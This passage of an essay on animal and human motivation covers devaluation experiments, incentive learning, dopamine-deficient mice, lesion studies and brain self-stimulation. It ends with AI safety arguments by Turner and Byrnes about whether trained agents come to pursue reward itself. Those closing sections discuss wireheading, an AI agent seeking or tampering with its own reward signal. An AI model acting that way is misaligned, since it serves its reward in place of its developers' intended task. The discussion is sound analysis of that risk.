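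Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting a rat eat its fill. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018) taught rats to press a lever for one food and push a tilting device for another. After eating about 9 grams of one food, control rats favoured the action that had earned the other. Other rats, in which a drug inhibited the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, used both actions about equally. Yet when these rats could eat either food, they preferred the one they had not just eaten, like the control rats. A rat can therefore prefer one food when eating without using that preference to choose between actions.

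Long training can have a similar effect in healthy rats. Adams found in 1982 that rats pressed a lever less for a devalued food if they had earned it 100 times, but not if they had earned it 500 times. This is classic evidence that goal-directed actions turn into habits.

Dayan and Berridge suggest another possibility, called defocusing, in which an animal trained for a long time might stop expecting a particular food and expect only "something tasty". If watermelon then made it ill, its dislike of watermelon would not affect the vaguer goal. They apply this idea to Peter Holland's 2004 experiment, in which a cue for a devalued food still made rats press harder for that food after long training, although they checked the food dish less in response to the cue. The proposal is speculative, but it supports Balleine and Dezfouli's warning against assuming that every action that fails the test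 is a habit.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that a change in hunger or thirst often has no immediate effect on lever pressing. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes three such cases:

| State during training | State during the test | Pressing or pulling before the rat has consumed the outcome in the new state |
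|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Does not fall |
| Full | Hungry | Does not rise |
| Hungry | Thirsty | Does not rise for sugar solution |

In each case, the rats adjusted once they had eaten the food or drunk the solution in the new state. This process, called incentive learning, did not require them to press the lever. The experimenters could simply give them the food, and the rats used what they had learned when they next had access to the lever.

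Suppose a hungry rat has learned that a pellet is worth 10 and that the effort of pressing a lever for it subtracts 2, so pressing is worth 10 − 2 = 8. If the rat is now full but has never eaten these pellets while full, it still plans, but with the outdated value of 10, so it keeps pressing. After eating a few free pellets, it learns that they are worth only 1 when it is full. Pressing is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it stops.

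Dickinson and Balleine concluded that bodily needs affect the value of a goal through experience. Hunger makes food better to eat, the animal notices this while eating, and it remembers the food as good in that state. The lecture *An Interface Problem* quotes them as writing that "goal-directed actions are liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation".

The rats that Alcaraz and colleagues tested could change their choices straight after a large meal because they had eaten the devalued food itself until they were tired of it, which gave them the experience they needed. The woman whose neighbour feeds her can likewise stay at home without first making a wasted trip, because she has eaten on a full stomach many times before.

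When its hunger changes, a rat may need new experience to adjust one action in a sequence but not another. In a 1995 experiment that Dayan describes in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, hungry rats had to perform one action and then another to get a pellet. Some rats then filled up on their ordinary food. They performed the first action as often as hungry rats but the second much less. If they had eaten some of the pellets while full, they performed the first action less too.

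Dickinson and Balleine think the second action, which came just before the food, was largely a response to food cues, and that such responses depend directly on hunger. The first action depended on the remembered value of the pellet. But the two actions also differed in how close they were to the food, so the experiment alone can't show which difference was responsible.

### Dopamine and opioids in incentive learning

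If dopamine trains all the brain's evaluations, blocking it should prevent rats from learning that a food has become more valuable. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*. They trained rats to work for sugar solution after three hours without food. Later, after 23 hours without food, the rats received some of the solution without having to work for it. One group was first given flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors.

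The rats licked faster when they were hungrier, with or without the drug. The next day, when the drug had worn off and no sugar was available, both groups worked harder for sugar than they did after tasting it when less hungry. This means the drug had not prevented them from learning the sugar's new value.

The dose was strong enough to affect behaviour in another experiment, where it stopped a sound associated with sugar from making rats press a lever more. Dopamine therefore seems necessary for this response to a cue but not for incentive learning. However, an injected drug is unlikely to block every receptor, so dopamine could still make a small contribution to it.

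The same laboratory had obtained a different result with opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. In a 2009 study, the researchers blocked opioid receptors in part of the amygdala while hungry rats tasted sugar. The rats licked as eagerly as others but did not later work harder for the sugar. Blocking them in the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum eliminated the extra licking, but the rats still worked harder afterwards.

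The opioid results complicate the idea that a hungry rat learns the worth of sugar by enjoying it more. If licking is a good measure of enjoyment, rats can learn that sugar has become more valuable without enjoying it more. But licking is only an indirect measure, and rats may learn from some other signal of the sugar's benefit. Later work suggested that opioids in the amygdala are needed to learn that a food has become better, but not to learn that it has become worse.

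### A sudden appetite for salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment in which rats did not need to learn from consumption. Tubes delivered solutions directly into the mouths of twelve rats. When a metal lever came out of one wall with a particular sound, a rat received a solution about three times as salty as seawater. When a lever came out of the opposite wall, the rat received sugar solution. A third lever was followed by no solution.

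The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them with drugs that imitate the body's signals of salt deficiency. Laboratory rats normally get plenty of salt, so this state was new to them.

The next day, the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never delivered anything and the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so they had not simply become more active or more interested in levers.

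Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the very salty solution since the day of the deficiency, so this change did not depend on their finding it unpleasant again.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have prepared the rats to find another lever attractive. This would not explain why salt deficiency changed the rats' response only to the salt lever. Dayan describes an older experiment that gave a similar result without levers. Rats tasted salt with either a bitter or a sour flavour, and sugar with the other one. When they first became short of salt, they preferred the flavour that had come with salt, even in plain water.

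Salt may be a special case, because a shortage of it is dangerous and rats seem to have an inborn appetite for it. The results are strong evidence that a bodily need can immediately change the value of a predicted outcome, but much weaker evidence that every need can.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge and his colleagues explain the rats' behaviour by incentive salience, a quality that makes a reward or a cue for it attractive and hard to ignore. They call this "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself, using both words as technical terms. For example, the smell of bread may draw a woman towards a bakery before she has any plan to eat. This can happen even if she doesn't enjoy the smell and knows she won't enjoy the bread.

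*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how the idea developed. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the motivating properties of the rewards they predict. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that a cue's effect depends on the animal's current bodily state, just as hunger makes food taste better.

Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998) that dopamine supplies incentive salience, not pleasure or learning about reward. The results of Wassum and colleagues agree with part of this, because blocking dopamine weakened rats' response to a cue but left their licking unchanged. Those results can't rule out a role for dopamine in learning, and the stimulation experiments with blocked cues suggest it has one.

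The salt experiment doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking". Most of the deficient rats also began to stick out their tongues or lick their paws at the salt lever, as rats do when something tastes good. Signs of both "wanting" and "liking" changed before the rats had tasted the solution while deficient.

The importance of dopamine in this experiment is also uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that neurons make after being active. It rose sharply in the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens when salt-deficient rats saw the salt lever. But the measurement can't show that dopamine made the lever attractive, and *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt.

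Dopamine release seems to track the current value of some rewards. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue caused less dopamine release soon after rats had eaten their fill, even though the cue had not been paired with the food since the meal. A prediction error can also produce this drop if the prediction depends on how full the rat is.

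### Why one stored value is not enough

Suppose temporal difference learning has given the salt lever a value of −4. If the lever next appears when the rat is short of salt, the stored value is still −4, so the rat should avoid it.

Treating salt deficiency as part of the learner's state doesn't solve the problem. The rat has never encountered the lever while deficient, so it has no stored value for that combination. It might start from 0 and ignore the lever, or reuse the old value of −4 and avoid it, but neither value gives it a reason to approach.

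Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, add a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's present state. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the attractiveness of a cue is:

attractiveness = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

In the rats' normal state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so r is unchanged. If r is −4 and nothing of value follows the salt, the lever's attractiveness is −4. If salt deficiency then raises log κ to 7, the lever's attractiveness rises to +3.

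Dayan and Berridge point out that the equation describes the reversal but doesn't explain how the brain achieves it. Salt deficiency has to raise κ for the salt lever but not for the sugar lever, so the brain must know which taste each lever predicts, and a single stored value can't supply this information.

*Reward Bases*, a computer model of learning about several kinds of reward, stores a separate prediction for each kind and weights each prediction by the animal's current state. In one example, sugar has a weight of 3 and salt normally has a weight of −4, but salt deficiency raises the weight of salt to 3.

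| Lever | Salt predicted | Sugar predicted | Normal value | Value when short of salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −4 | 3 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This kind of learner adjusts at once without searching through possible futures. Dayan and Berridge call the rats' evaluation model-based because it uses the identity of the outcome, but they acknowledge that the mechanism could be very simple. The lever might only need to activate part of the brain's response to the taste of salt, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. The salt result therefore rules out a single stored value as the explanation, but it does not show that the rats planned.

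The rats also could not have learned the new weight from experience, since they had never tasted salt while deficient. Most of it must have come from evolution, although the rats had learned that the lever predicted salt.

### Responses to cues and chosen actions

Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because the salt rats approached a cue, whereas most of the rats in Dickinson and Balleine's experiments had to choose an action for its consequences. They note that other rats, newly short of salt, did not perform actions that had previously produced it until they had tasted it again. A bodily need might therefore change responses to cues directly but affect chosen actions only through incentive learning.

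Some experiments don't fit this division. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that rats work more for salt the first time they are short of it, before they can relearn its value. Robinson and Berridge reply that a lever that has delivered salt is also a cue for salt, so a rat may press it because it finds the lever itself attractive. This is plausible, but it makes the division hard to test, because almost any action involves an object that could become a cue.

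Nathaniel Daw and colleagues have proposed a different explanation, which Dayan and Berridge take seriously. The planning system may be able to work out what a food should be worth in a new state but be uncertain of the answer, so a habit controls the action until the animal tastes the food and becomes more certain. On this view, a full rat that keeps pressing already has some idea that the pellets are worth less, and tasting them makes it confident enough to act on that idea. Responses to cues may change sooner because the rat doesn't also have to judge whether its action will work.

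To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to vary how certain a rat is about a food's new value without letting it taste the food. They would also have to compare cues and actions for the same outcome, in the same rats and with the same change in need. The experiment with two actions comes closest to this comparison, but it used only hunger.

### What each view of goals must concede

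Byrnes can explain the salt experiment well. One thought assessor forecasts the taste of salt, and the hypothalamus, which receives signals that the body is short of salt, gives the thought of the lever a positive valence. But the valence assessor had learned only that the lever was bad, so his explanation depends largely on the assessors that forecast particular outcomes. Incentive learning is harder for him to explain. In his cake example, nausea lowers the valence of ringing the bakery because an assessor forecasts eating. A full rat's thought of pressing for pellets should lose its appeal in the same way, yet the rat keeps pressing. He could reply that this thought produces too weak a forecast of eating, but that would need independent evidence. He would also have to accept that animals can learn the value of a goal while their dopamine receptors are largely blocked.

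Theorists who treat goals as more basic than reward can point out that devaluation changes an action by changing how much the animal wants its outcome. But a rat often learns how much it wants a food by eating it, so in these cases the reward comes before the goal has its current value. O'Reilly and colleagues suppose that the brain estimates an outcome's value in the animal's current state, but rats often can't do this accurately in a state they haven't experienced. Juechems and Summerfield can explain why a pellet is less rewarding to a full rat, but the rat needs to know this before it presses the lever. These findings don't threaten the claim that people can adopt an abstract goal and treat success as rewarding.

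In Pezzulo and colleagues' version of active inference, an animal learns which sensations lead to which bodily changes, but the salt rats had had no chance to learn that a salty taste would relieve a deficiency. The theory can therefore account for their behaviour only if some of these connections are innate. It also has to explain why a full rat, which has often felt the effects of eating, doesn't use that knowledge to stop pressing.

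## What remains when cortex or dopamine is lost

If Byrnes is right that drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, an animal without a cortex should still want food but be worse at working out how to get it. Researchers cannot do the opposite and remove the drives while leaving the cortex, because the brainstem also controls breathing. They have come closest by depriving mice of dopamine and by studying people with damage to the basal ganglia. These are imperfect substitutes because dopamine and the basal ganglia help to turn needs into action but do not detect the needs.

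### Rats and cats without a neocortex

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologist David Oakley removed 98.8% of the neocortex from rats and trained them to choose between a door with horizontal stripes and one with vertical stripes to get food (reviewed in Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi, 2019, *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*). They learned which door to choose in about as many trials as normal rats, and they ran faster. They had more trouble than normal rats when Oakley moved the food to the door with the other stripes.

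In a later experiment, reported in *Performance on a differential reinforcement of low-rate schedule in neodecorticated rats*, Jaldow and Oakley (1990) gave rats diluted milk for pressing a lever, but only if they had waited at least 12 seconds since their last press. Pressing too early restarted the wait. Five of the rats had lost about 99% of their neocortex. These rats learned to press the lever in four sessions, while rats given sham surgery took between five and six, a difference that was not statistically significant.

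Over 60 daily sessions, the rats without a neocortex cut their presses from about 418 to 250 per session, and the sham-operated rats cut theirs from about 339 to 126. By the end, the rats without a neocortex were most likely to press once the 12 seconds had passed, so they had learned something about the timing. But they still pressed early much more often than the sham-operated rats and earned less milk.

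The normal rats had found a good way to wait. They typically pressed the lever, crossed to the other side of the box, gnawed the light cover above the second lever and came back. The rats without a neocortex wandered all over the box in sequences that kept changing. Jaldow and Oakley suggest that the lit lever attracted them too strongly, because similar rats had made more contact with a lit lever that predicted food than normal rats had. So a cue for food can still attract rats without a neocortex, perhaps too strongly.

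They also suggest that the rats could not use a place as part of a plan for waiting. Jaldow and Oakley cite a 1984 study by Whishaw and Kolb that supports this. It found that rats without a neocortex could still learn to respond to a cue but not the location of a place. This failure matters more for theories of planning than the trouble with reversal does, because a rat that can't remember where a place is can't plan a route to it.

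Cats can also do a lot without a cortex. Bjursten and colleagues removed it from both sides of the brain in seven kittens within 13 days of birth. Sattin and colleagues report that the kittens found their mothers' nipples and suckled, and at a month old they left their box, ate their mothers' food and played. They later became withdrawn. At five months, two of them found their way through a labyrinth, though more slowly than an ordinary cat. One learned to choose a black cup over a white one in 80 to 100% of trials. When both cups were black, it found the food only half the time, so it had not been following the smell.

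These animals sought food and learned new ways to get it, which supports the claim that the neocortex is not the source of all motivation. But none of these experiments included outcome devaluation, so they can't show whether an animal without a neocortex can act for a goal in the psychologists' sense.

### Mice that cannot make dopamine

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported engineering mice whose dopamine neurons lacked an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, but they gradually stop moving and eating and die at about three weeks. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the mice survive and feed normally if treatment with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, restores striatal dopamine to just 10% of its usual level.

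Mice without dopamine would starve if left alone, but they still prefer sugar solution to water. Cannon and Palmiter (2003) showed this in *Reward without Dopamine*, using a device that counts licks. The mice can therefore still tell which of two drinks is better, so their failure to eat does not show that dopamine is what makes food worth eating.

Difficulty with movement may explain part of the starvation. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that the mice have trouble eating hard pellets, so the experimenters gave them a soft gel. Even 72 hours after their last L-dopa, the mice spent about as long eating as normal mice, but they took in less food. Low dopamine can also occur with too much movement, as in the dopamine-deficient mice described in *Therapeutic Effects of Quetiapine and 5-HT1A Receptor Agonism on Hyperactivity*.

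To test whether the mice can learn about rewards, experimenters had to get them moving without giving them dopamine. Palmiter's laboratory used caffeine, which makes these mice walk around and eat. In a 2005 experiment, mice on caffeine explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They chose arms at random, though they ate the food when they found it. The experimenters then gave them L-dopa, and on the first day of testing the mice preferred the arm with food. They must have learned where the food was while they had almost no dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine*, a 2005 commentary on the experiment, concludes that the brain does not need dopamine to learn about reward.

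That conclusion is too broad. The mice behaved much like Tolman and Honzik's rats, which learned the layout of a maze but used it only once there was food to reach. A mouse could learn that there is food in the left arm as a fact about the maze, and act on it later, when dopamine makes the food attractive enough to seek. Learning such a fact may not require a reward signal.

*Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice* (Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter, 2005) reports a result that is harder to explain in this way. For three days, mice with less than 1% of normal dopamine received morphine in one compartment of a box and salt water in another. When the experimenters later gave them caffeine and tested them, the mice preferred the morphine compartment if the dose had been 5 or 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but not if it had been 2.5. Another group given the lowest dose did show a preference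 if they had L-dopa during the tests. The mice had evidently learned to associate the compartment with something good, and dopamine helped them act on that association.

Dopamine seems to matter more when a mouse has to learn which action brings food. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) first trained ten mice on L-dopa to press either of two levers for food. Then only the lever under a blinking light delivered pellets. Over 12 days, five mice on L-dopa learned to prefer that lever, while five on caffeine did not. When the caffeine group received L-dopa for the next 12 days, they had to learn the preference, whereas the mice in the maze had shown one from the start. The caffeine group improved faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something earlier.

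The failure could mean that a mouse without dopamine cannot connect a press with its result. It could also mean that the mouse has too little interest in the pellet to go straight to it, so the food reaches its mouth long after the press that earned it. Mice on L-dopa went to collect each pellet within about five seconds, whereas mice on caffeine often wandered around the box first and took longer to reach the food as the days went by. Robinson and colleagues accept that their results fit both explanations.

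They then used a virus to restore dopamine mainly to the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum. These mice learned as well as normal mice and worked as hard, even when earning six pellets took 300 presses. Dopamine in the dorsal striatum is therefore enough for this kind of learning and effort in an otherwise dopamine-deficient brain. This is surprising because so much research on motivation concerns the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum.

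*Dopamine, behavior, and addiction* goes much further, concluding from the starvation that mice without dopamine have only reflexes and never learn to seek food or other rewards. The maze and morphine experiments count against this, but all the mice in them had been kept alive by daily L-dopa, which restores dopamine signalling for about eight hours at a time. They had plenty of chances to learn what food was and how to get it before the experimenters tested them without dopamine. An animal that had never had dopamine might learn much less.

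### When food costs effort

Complete loss of dopamine affects so many functions that the effects are hard to separate. John Salamone and his colleagues instead reduced dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats, then let them either press a lever for pellets they liked or eat ordinary chow from the floor of the box without working. Normal rats mostly pressed the lever, while rats with less dopamine ate more of the chow. According to *Putting desire on a budget*, changes in dopamine did not alter which food the rats preferred when both were freely available.

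Suppose the pellets are worth 10, the chow is worth 5 and pressing the lever costs 3. Losing dopamine could make the work seem more costly, or it could make all food seem less valuable:

| Effect of losing dopamine | Pellets, after the cost of pressing | Free chow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 | Pellets |
| Pressing costs twice as much | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 | Chow |
| Food is worth half as much | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2.5 | Chow |

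Either change makes the rat switch to chow, and either way it would still prefer pellets if it didn't have to work for them, so we can't tell from the switch alone which change occurred. But a rat that valued all food less should eat less chow, and the rats in these experiments ate more. Salamone and Correa (2012), in *The Mysterious Motivational Functions of Mesolimbic Dopamine*, conclude that dopamine in the accumbens helps animals exert effort and keep at a task but is not responsible for appetite.

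A related experiment by the same group makes it less likely that the rats were simply less able to press. Rats with depleted dopamine avoided climbing a barrier to reach a larger meal if there was a smaller one nearby, but they climbed it when there was no food anywhere else. Even so, Salamone and Correa do not think movement and motivation can be fully separated. A hungry rat runs faster through a maze, and it is hard to say whether hunger has changed its motivation, its control of movement or both.

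This is a problem for theories that treat dopamine as the brain's measure of how good things are. A rat that finds food as good as ever but won't work for it has lost something other than its evaluation of food. In Byrnes's terms, the thought of eating would still have a positive valence, but the thought of pressing the lever would no longer be attractive enough to outcompete other thoughts. His theory can describe this, but it doesn't explain why losing dopamine should affect the second thought so much more than the first.

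### People who act only when someone asks them to

People with auto-activation deficit may sit for hours without speaking or doing anything and later say that their minds were empty. They are not paralysed, and many don't seem sad. If someone asks them a question or gives them a task, they can often reason and act almost normally, but they become inactive again when it is over. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described the condition in the 1980s in patients with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. Carbon monoxide poisoning is one cause.

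If the woman with the empty kitchen had this condition, she would still be able to plan, but her hunger would not prompt her to. If a neighbour asked how she could get dinner, she could explain that the bakery often shuts early and the supermarket is a safer choice. She might well go there if he told her to, but if nobody said anything, she could stay in her chair until the shops had closed.

O'Reilly and colleagues could readily explain this. In their model, a signal through the basal ganglia commits a person to a goal after the prefrontal cortex has weighed it up, so damage to the basal ganglia should leave people able to compare options but unable to adopt one. Byrnes could answer that thought assessors in the striatum no longer give any thought a positive valence, so no thought lasts long enough to become a plan. This would explain why the patients describe their minds as empty. Both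 accounts still have to explain why a request from someone else works so well at getting the patients to act. If it works because they want to please others, at least one kind of evaluation has survived and can still motivate them.

Damage to the caudate nucleus, one part of the striatum, has less consistent effects. *Why do we have a caudate nucleus?* (Villablanca, 2010) lists loss of drive among the main symptoms in people, but also hyperactivity and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Villablanca's own cats, after losing the caudate on both sides, followed people, other cats and moving objects around the laboratory, purring and trying to touch them. This behaviour never wore off in cats that had lost at least 65% of the caudate.

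The same cats needed fewer trials than other cats to learn which side of a T-shaped maze had food, but they found it very hard to switch when the food moved and kept returning to the old side. They were still sensitive to danger, and learned not to step down from a safe platform after a single mild shock. They seem to have kept the tendency to approach things but lost some control over what they approached.

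### People who act but choose badly

People with damage to the orbitofrontal or ventromedial prefrontal cortex can usually start things for themselves, but they have difficulty choosing what to do. In a gambling task that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues introduced in the 1990s, people draw cards from four decks. Each card in the two bad decks wins $100, but occasional losses average $125 a card, so the player loses an average of $25 a card. Each card in the two good decks wins $50 and losses average $25, so the player gains an average of $25 a card. Most healthy people gradually move to the good decks. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep drawing from the bad ones, although many of them do well on intelligence tests.

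These patients still want to win, so they have kept the goal, but it is less clear what they have lost. Damasio proposes that they lack the bodily feelings that normally warn people away from a bad option. But the bad decks seem better at first because the large losses come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference. People and monkeys with orbitofrontal damage often have trouble when a reward moves from one option to another. Slow relearning could therefore explain much of the result without any general failure to value the future.

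How well patients with ventromedial damage choose also depends on the task. In the experiment by Holton and colleagues, most people stuck with a goal for too long, and these patients did better than other patients because they were readier to give it up.

Villablanca's cats showed nearly the reverse of the pattern seen in these two groups of patients. Cats without a caudate approached everything, while cats that had lost their frontal cortex were timid, hard to motivate and erratic at their tasks. This is a reason not to conclude from the patients that the basal ganglia start actions and the prefrontal cortex chooses between them. The comparison is only rough, because the surgery in cats removed far more of the frontal lobes than most patients have lost, and the damage in auto-activation deficit often includes parts of the basal ganglia outside the caudate.

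### What damage can and cannot show

If an animal can no longer do something after losing part of its brain, that part was probably necessary for doing it in the usual way, at least at the time of the test. But the ability wasn't necessarily located there. A broken ankle would stop the woman from getting to the supermarket, even though her desire for dinner doesn't depend on her ankle. Villablanca makes this kind of leap by proposing that the caudate's specific function is to control approach and attachment, including romantic love. The cats' behaviour shows that the caudate normally restrains or directs approach, but it can't show that attachment originates there.

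If an ability survives the loss of a brain part, that part is not essential for it, but may still have produced it before the damage. In *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019) describe a principle they find in both robots and nervous systems, that lower levels can produce behaviour by themselves and higher levels adjust it. If brains are built this way, removing the cortex reveals what the lower levels can do alone, which may be quite different from what they do in a healthy animal.

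Recovery makes the evidence harder to interpret. Oakley's rats often would not eat or drink after surgery, so the experimenters fed them by hand for about two weeks, and the timing experiment began more than three months later. Someone who saw the rats only in those first two weeks might have concluded that rats need a neocortex to want food. Brains that lose tissue early can also reorganise. When Villablanca and colleagues removed frontal cortex from one side of the brain in unborn kittens, the caudate on that side grew unusually large, but this did not happen after similar surgery in adult cats. The kittens without a cortex may therefore have had more capable subcortical structures than an ordinary cat has.

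Small remnants can also matter. The 1% of neocortex left in Oakley's rats is unlikely to explain everything they learned, but a mouse can feed normally with a tenth of its usual striatal dopamine. If an animal's appetite is unchanged after a drug or lesion removes 80% of its dopamine, appetite may still depend on the remaining 20%.

### Drives without planning, and planning without drives

An animal with almost no neocortex can clearly have drives, seek what satisfies them and learn new ways to get it. This favours Byrnes's view that the basic evaluations come from below the cortex. It gives less support to the broader idea of "drives without planning", because these animals kept the hippocampus and striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. They may even have kept a simple form of planning. An outcome devaluation experiment would test this directly.

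No patient or animal described here has lost every built-in evaluation and still chosen its own goals, so the case for "planning without drives" is weaker than it looks. People with auto-activation deficit can still reason about means and ends, though they hardly ever do so unprompted. But their hypothalamus and brainstem are usually intact, and someone else has to supply a goal before they do much planning. Dopamine-deficient mice still prefer sugar, so they have not lost their drives either. Both cases support a distinction between evaluating an outcome and being moved to pursue it.

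## Whether trained agents come to pursue reward itself

An animal that has learned from a reward signal might want food or the signal itself. The two normally arrive together, so watching it eat can't show which it wants. Electrical stimulation of the brain can deliver something like the signal without the food.

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds sent brief electrical pulses into a rat's brain as it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse. Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that stimulating this area of the forebrain, and several others, could reinforce behaviour.

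*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal. With the current off, they soon pressed it five times an hour or less, compared with at least 200 times an hour with it on and up to 7,000 at the most effective brain sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. To reach the next pedal, well-fed rats crossed a floor that gave them painful shocks, and they put up with far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for a meal.

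To test whether the pedal had merely trapped the rats in a compulsion, Olds put the stimulation at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three, even though they had received no pulses since the day before. They had evidently learned where the stimulation was and ran to get it.

It is less clear what the rats were running for. At some brain sites, hungry rats pressed for stimulation more than full ones did, and at others pressing depended on male sex hormone. In one rat, stimulation that it would work for also made it eat almost 50% more. The stimulation may therefore have resembled food or sex more than an all-purpose reward signal.

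People who stimulate their own brains by pressing a button can describe what they are pressing for. In the early 1960s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a few patients such buttons, in work that later drew heavy ethical criticism. One man most often pressed the button for a site that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, although the feeling frustrated him. Frequent pressing therefore does not necessarily indicate pleasure. He seems to have been pressing for the memory, which never came.

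### What reward does to a learner

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that his colleagues often confuse the reward that trains an agent with what the agent wants. His essay is about policy gradient methods, which adjust how an agent tends to act without giving it a model of the world.

Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. A single number, θ (theta), sets how likely the robot is to pick up a can it sees:

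probability = 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

After it picks up a can, a standard policy gradient method changes θ as follows:

new θ = old θ + learning rate × reward × (1 − probability)

If θ starts at 0, the probability is 50%. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the first success raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, and the second brings the probability to 71%. Reward appears only in the rule that changes θ. When the robot next sees a can, its choice depends on θ and the camera image, so it can become very good at collecting rubbish without representing reward.

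In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, such as those a robot uses to recognise a can and reach for it. In Dretske's terms, reward is a structuring cause of the robot's behaviour, and it need not be what the robot is trying to get.

Turner accepts that an agent can come to want reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about friends and the nearby shop, the reward strengthens those thoughts. If they are thinking about how the pizza will activate their reward circuitry, the reward strengthens that thought instead, and they become a little more interested in reward for its own sake. But the thought has to occur before reward can strengthen it, and Turner sees no reason to expect it in a robot looking at rubbish.

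Turner argues that if the robot later works out that the engineer's button produces the reward, it would have a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and the robot would then collect less rubbish. People can similarly refuse a drug because they know it would change what they care about. Mathematical proofs that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour don't contradict this, because they assume that the learner explores enough to discover that behaviour. A robot that avoids the button may not, just as someone who never tries cocaine doesn't learn from experience how rewarding it is.

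Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is useful because experimenters can test it. But it is awkward for his claim about people, because he thinks most of them would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He can reply that pleasure is not the reward signal, and that people care about many other things more than either.

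### A planner and the demon that edits her desires

Agents that plan need a separate argument, because they can consider which action would bring the most reward. Byrnes gives one in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He imagines an agent called Dedra, who understands the world and plans to get what she desires, and a demon that edits her desires. The demon can see the reward signal and how far Dedra thinks her desires are being met, but it knows nothing about the world.

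If Dedra gives a situation 10 points and the reward signal turns out to be −5, the demon makes whatever she is thinking about less desirable to her. The demon can only use crude rules like this. After years of such edits, Dedra may want food, friends and a quiet house. Together they form a system that learns to get reward, but Dedra makes her plans to get those things.

She could also come to want the reward signal itself, since a well-informed planner knows that it exists. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments like Olds's. Byrnes distinguishes a weak form, in which she would like more reward if nothing else changed, from a strong form, in which she cares only about reward. He expects nearly all people to have at most the weak form, for three reasons.

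One is timing, because if credit goes mainly to what came just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal itself arrives slightly too late to get much. Byrnes also suspects that the brain may credit simple sensory cues more readily than abstract ideas such as "the signal in my brain", though he says he is still confused about how this works.

His best reason is that the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit. Suppose a child learns that sweets are rewarding. Years later, she reads that a certain pattern of activity in her brain accompanies eating them. She already predicts the whole reward, so the demon has no error to correct. She learns a fact about her brain without starting to want the pattern. The same effect occurs in rats, where it is called blocking.

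This protection would fail if something could produce a prediction error directly. No earlier cue predicts a rat's first pulse from an electrode, so the rat's brain can credit the pedal. If the pulse also activates dopamine neurons, it may add to the prediction error however well the rat expects it, and the error would never fall to zero. Olds's rats went on pressing at the same rate for months, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Byrnes's argument is therefore more reassuring about a planner that only knows about its reward signal than about one that has already tampered with it.

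### Why training might favour reward-seeking

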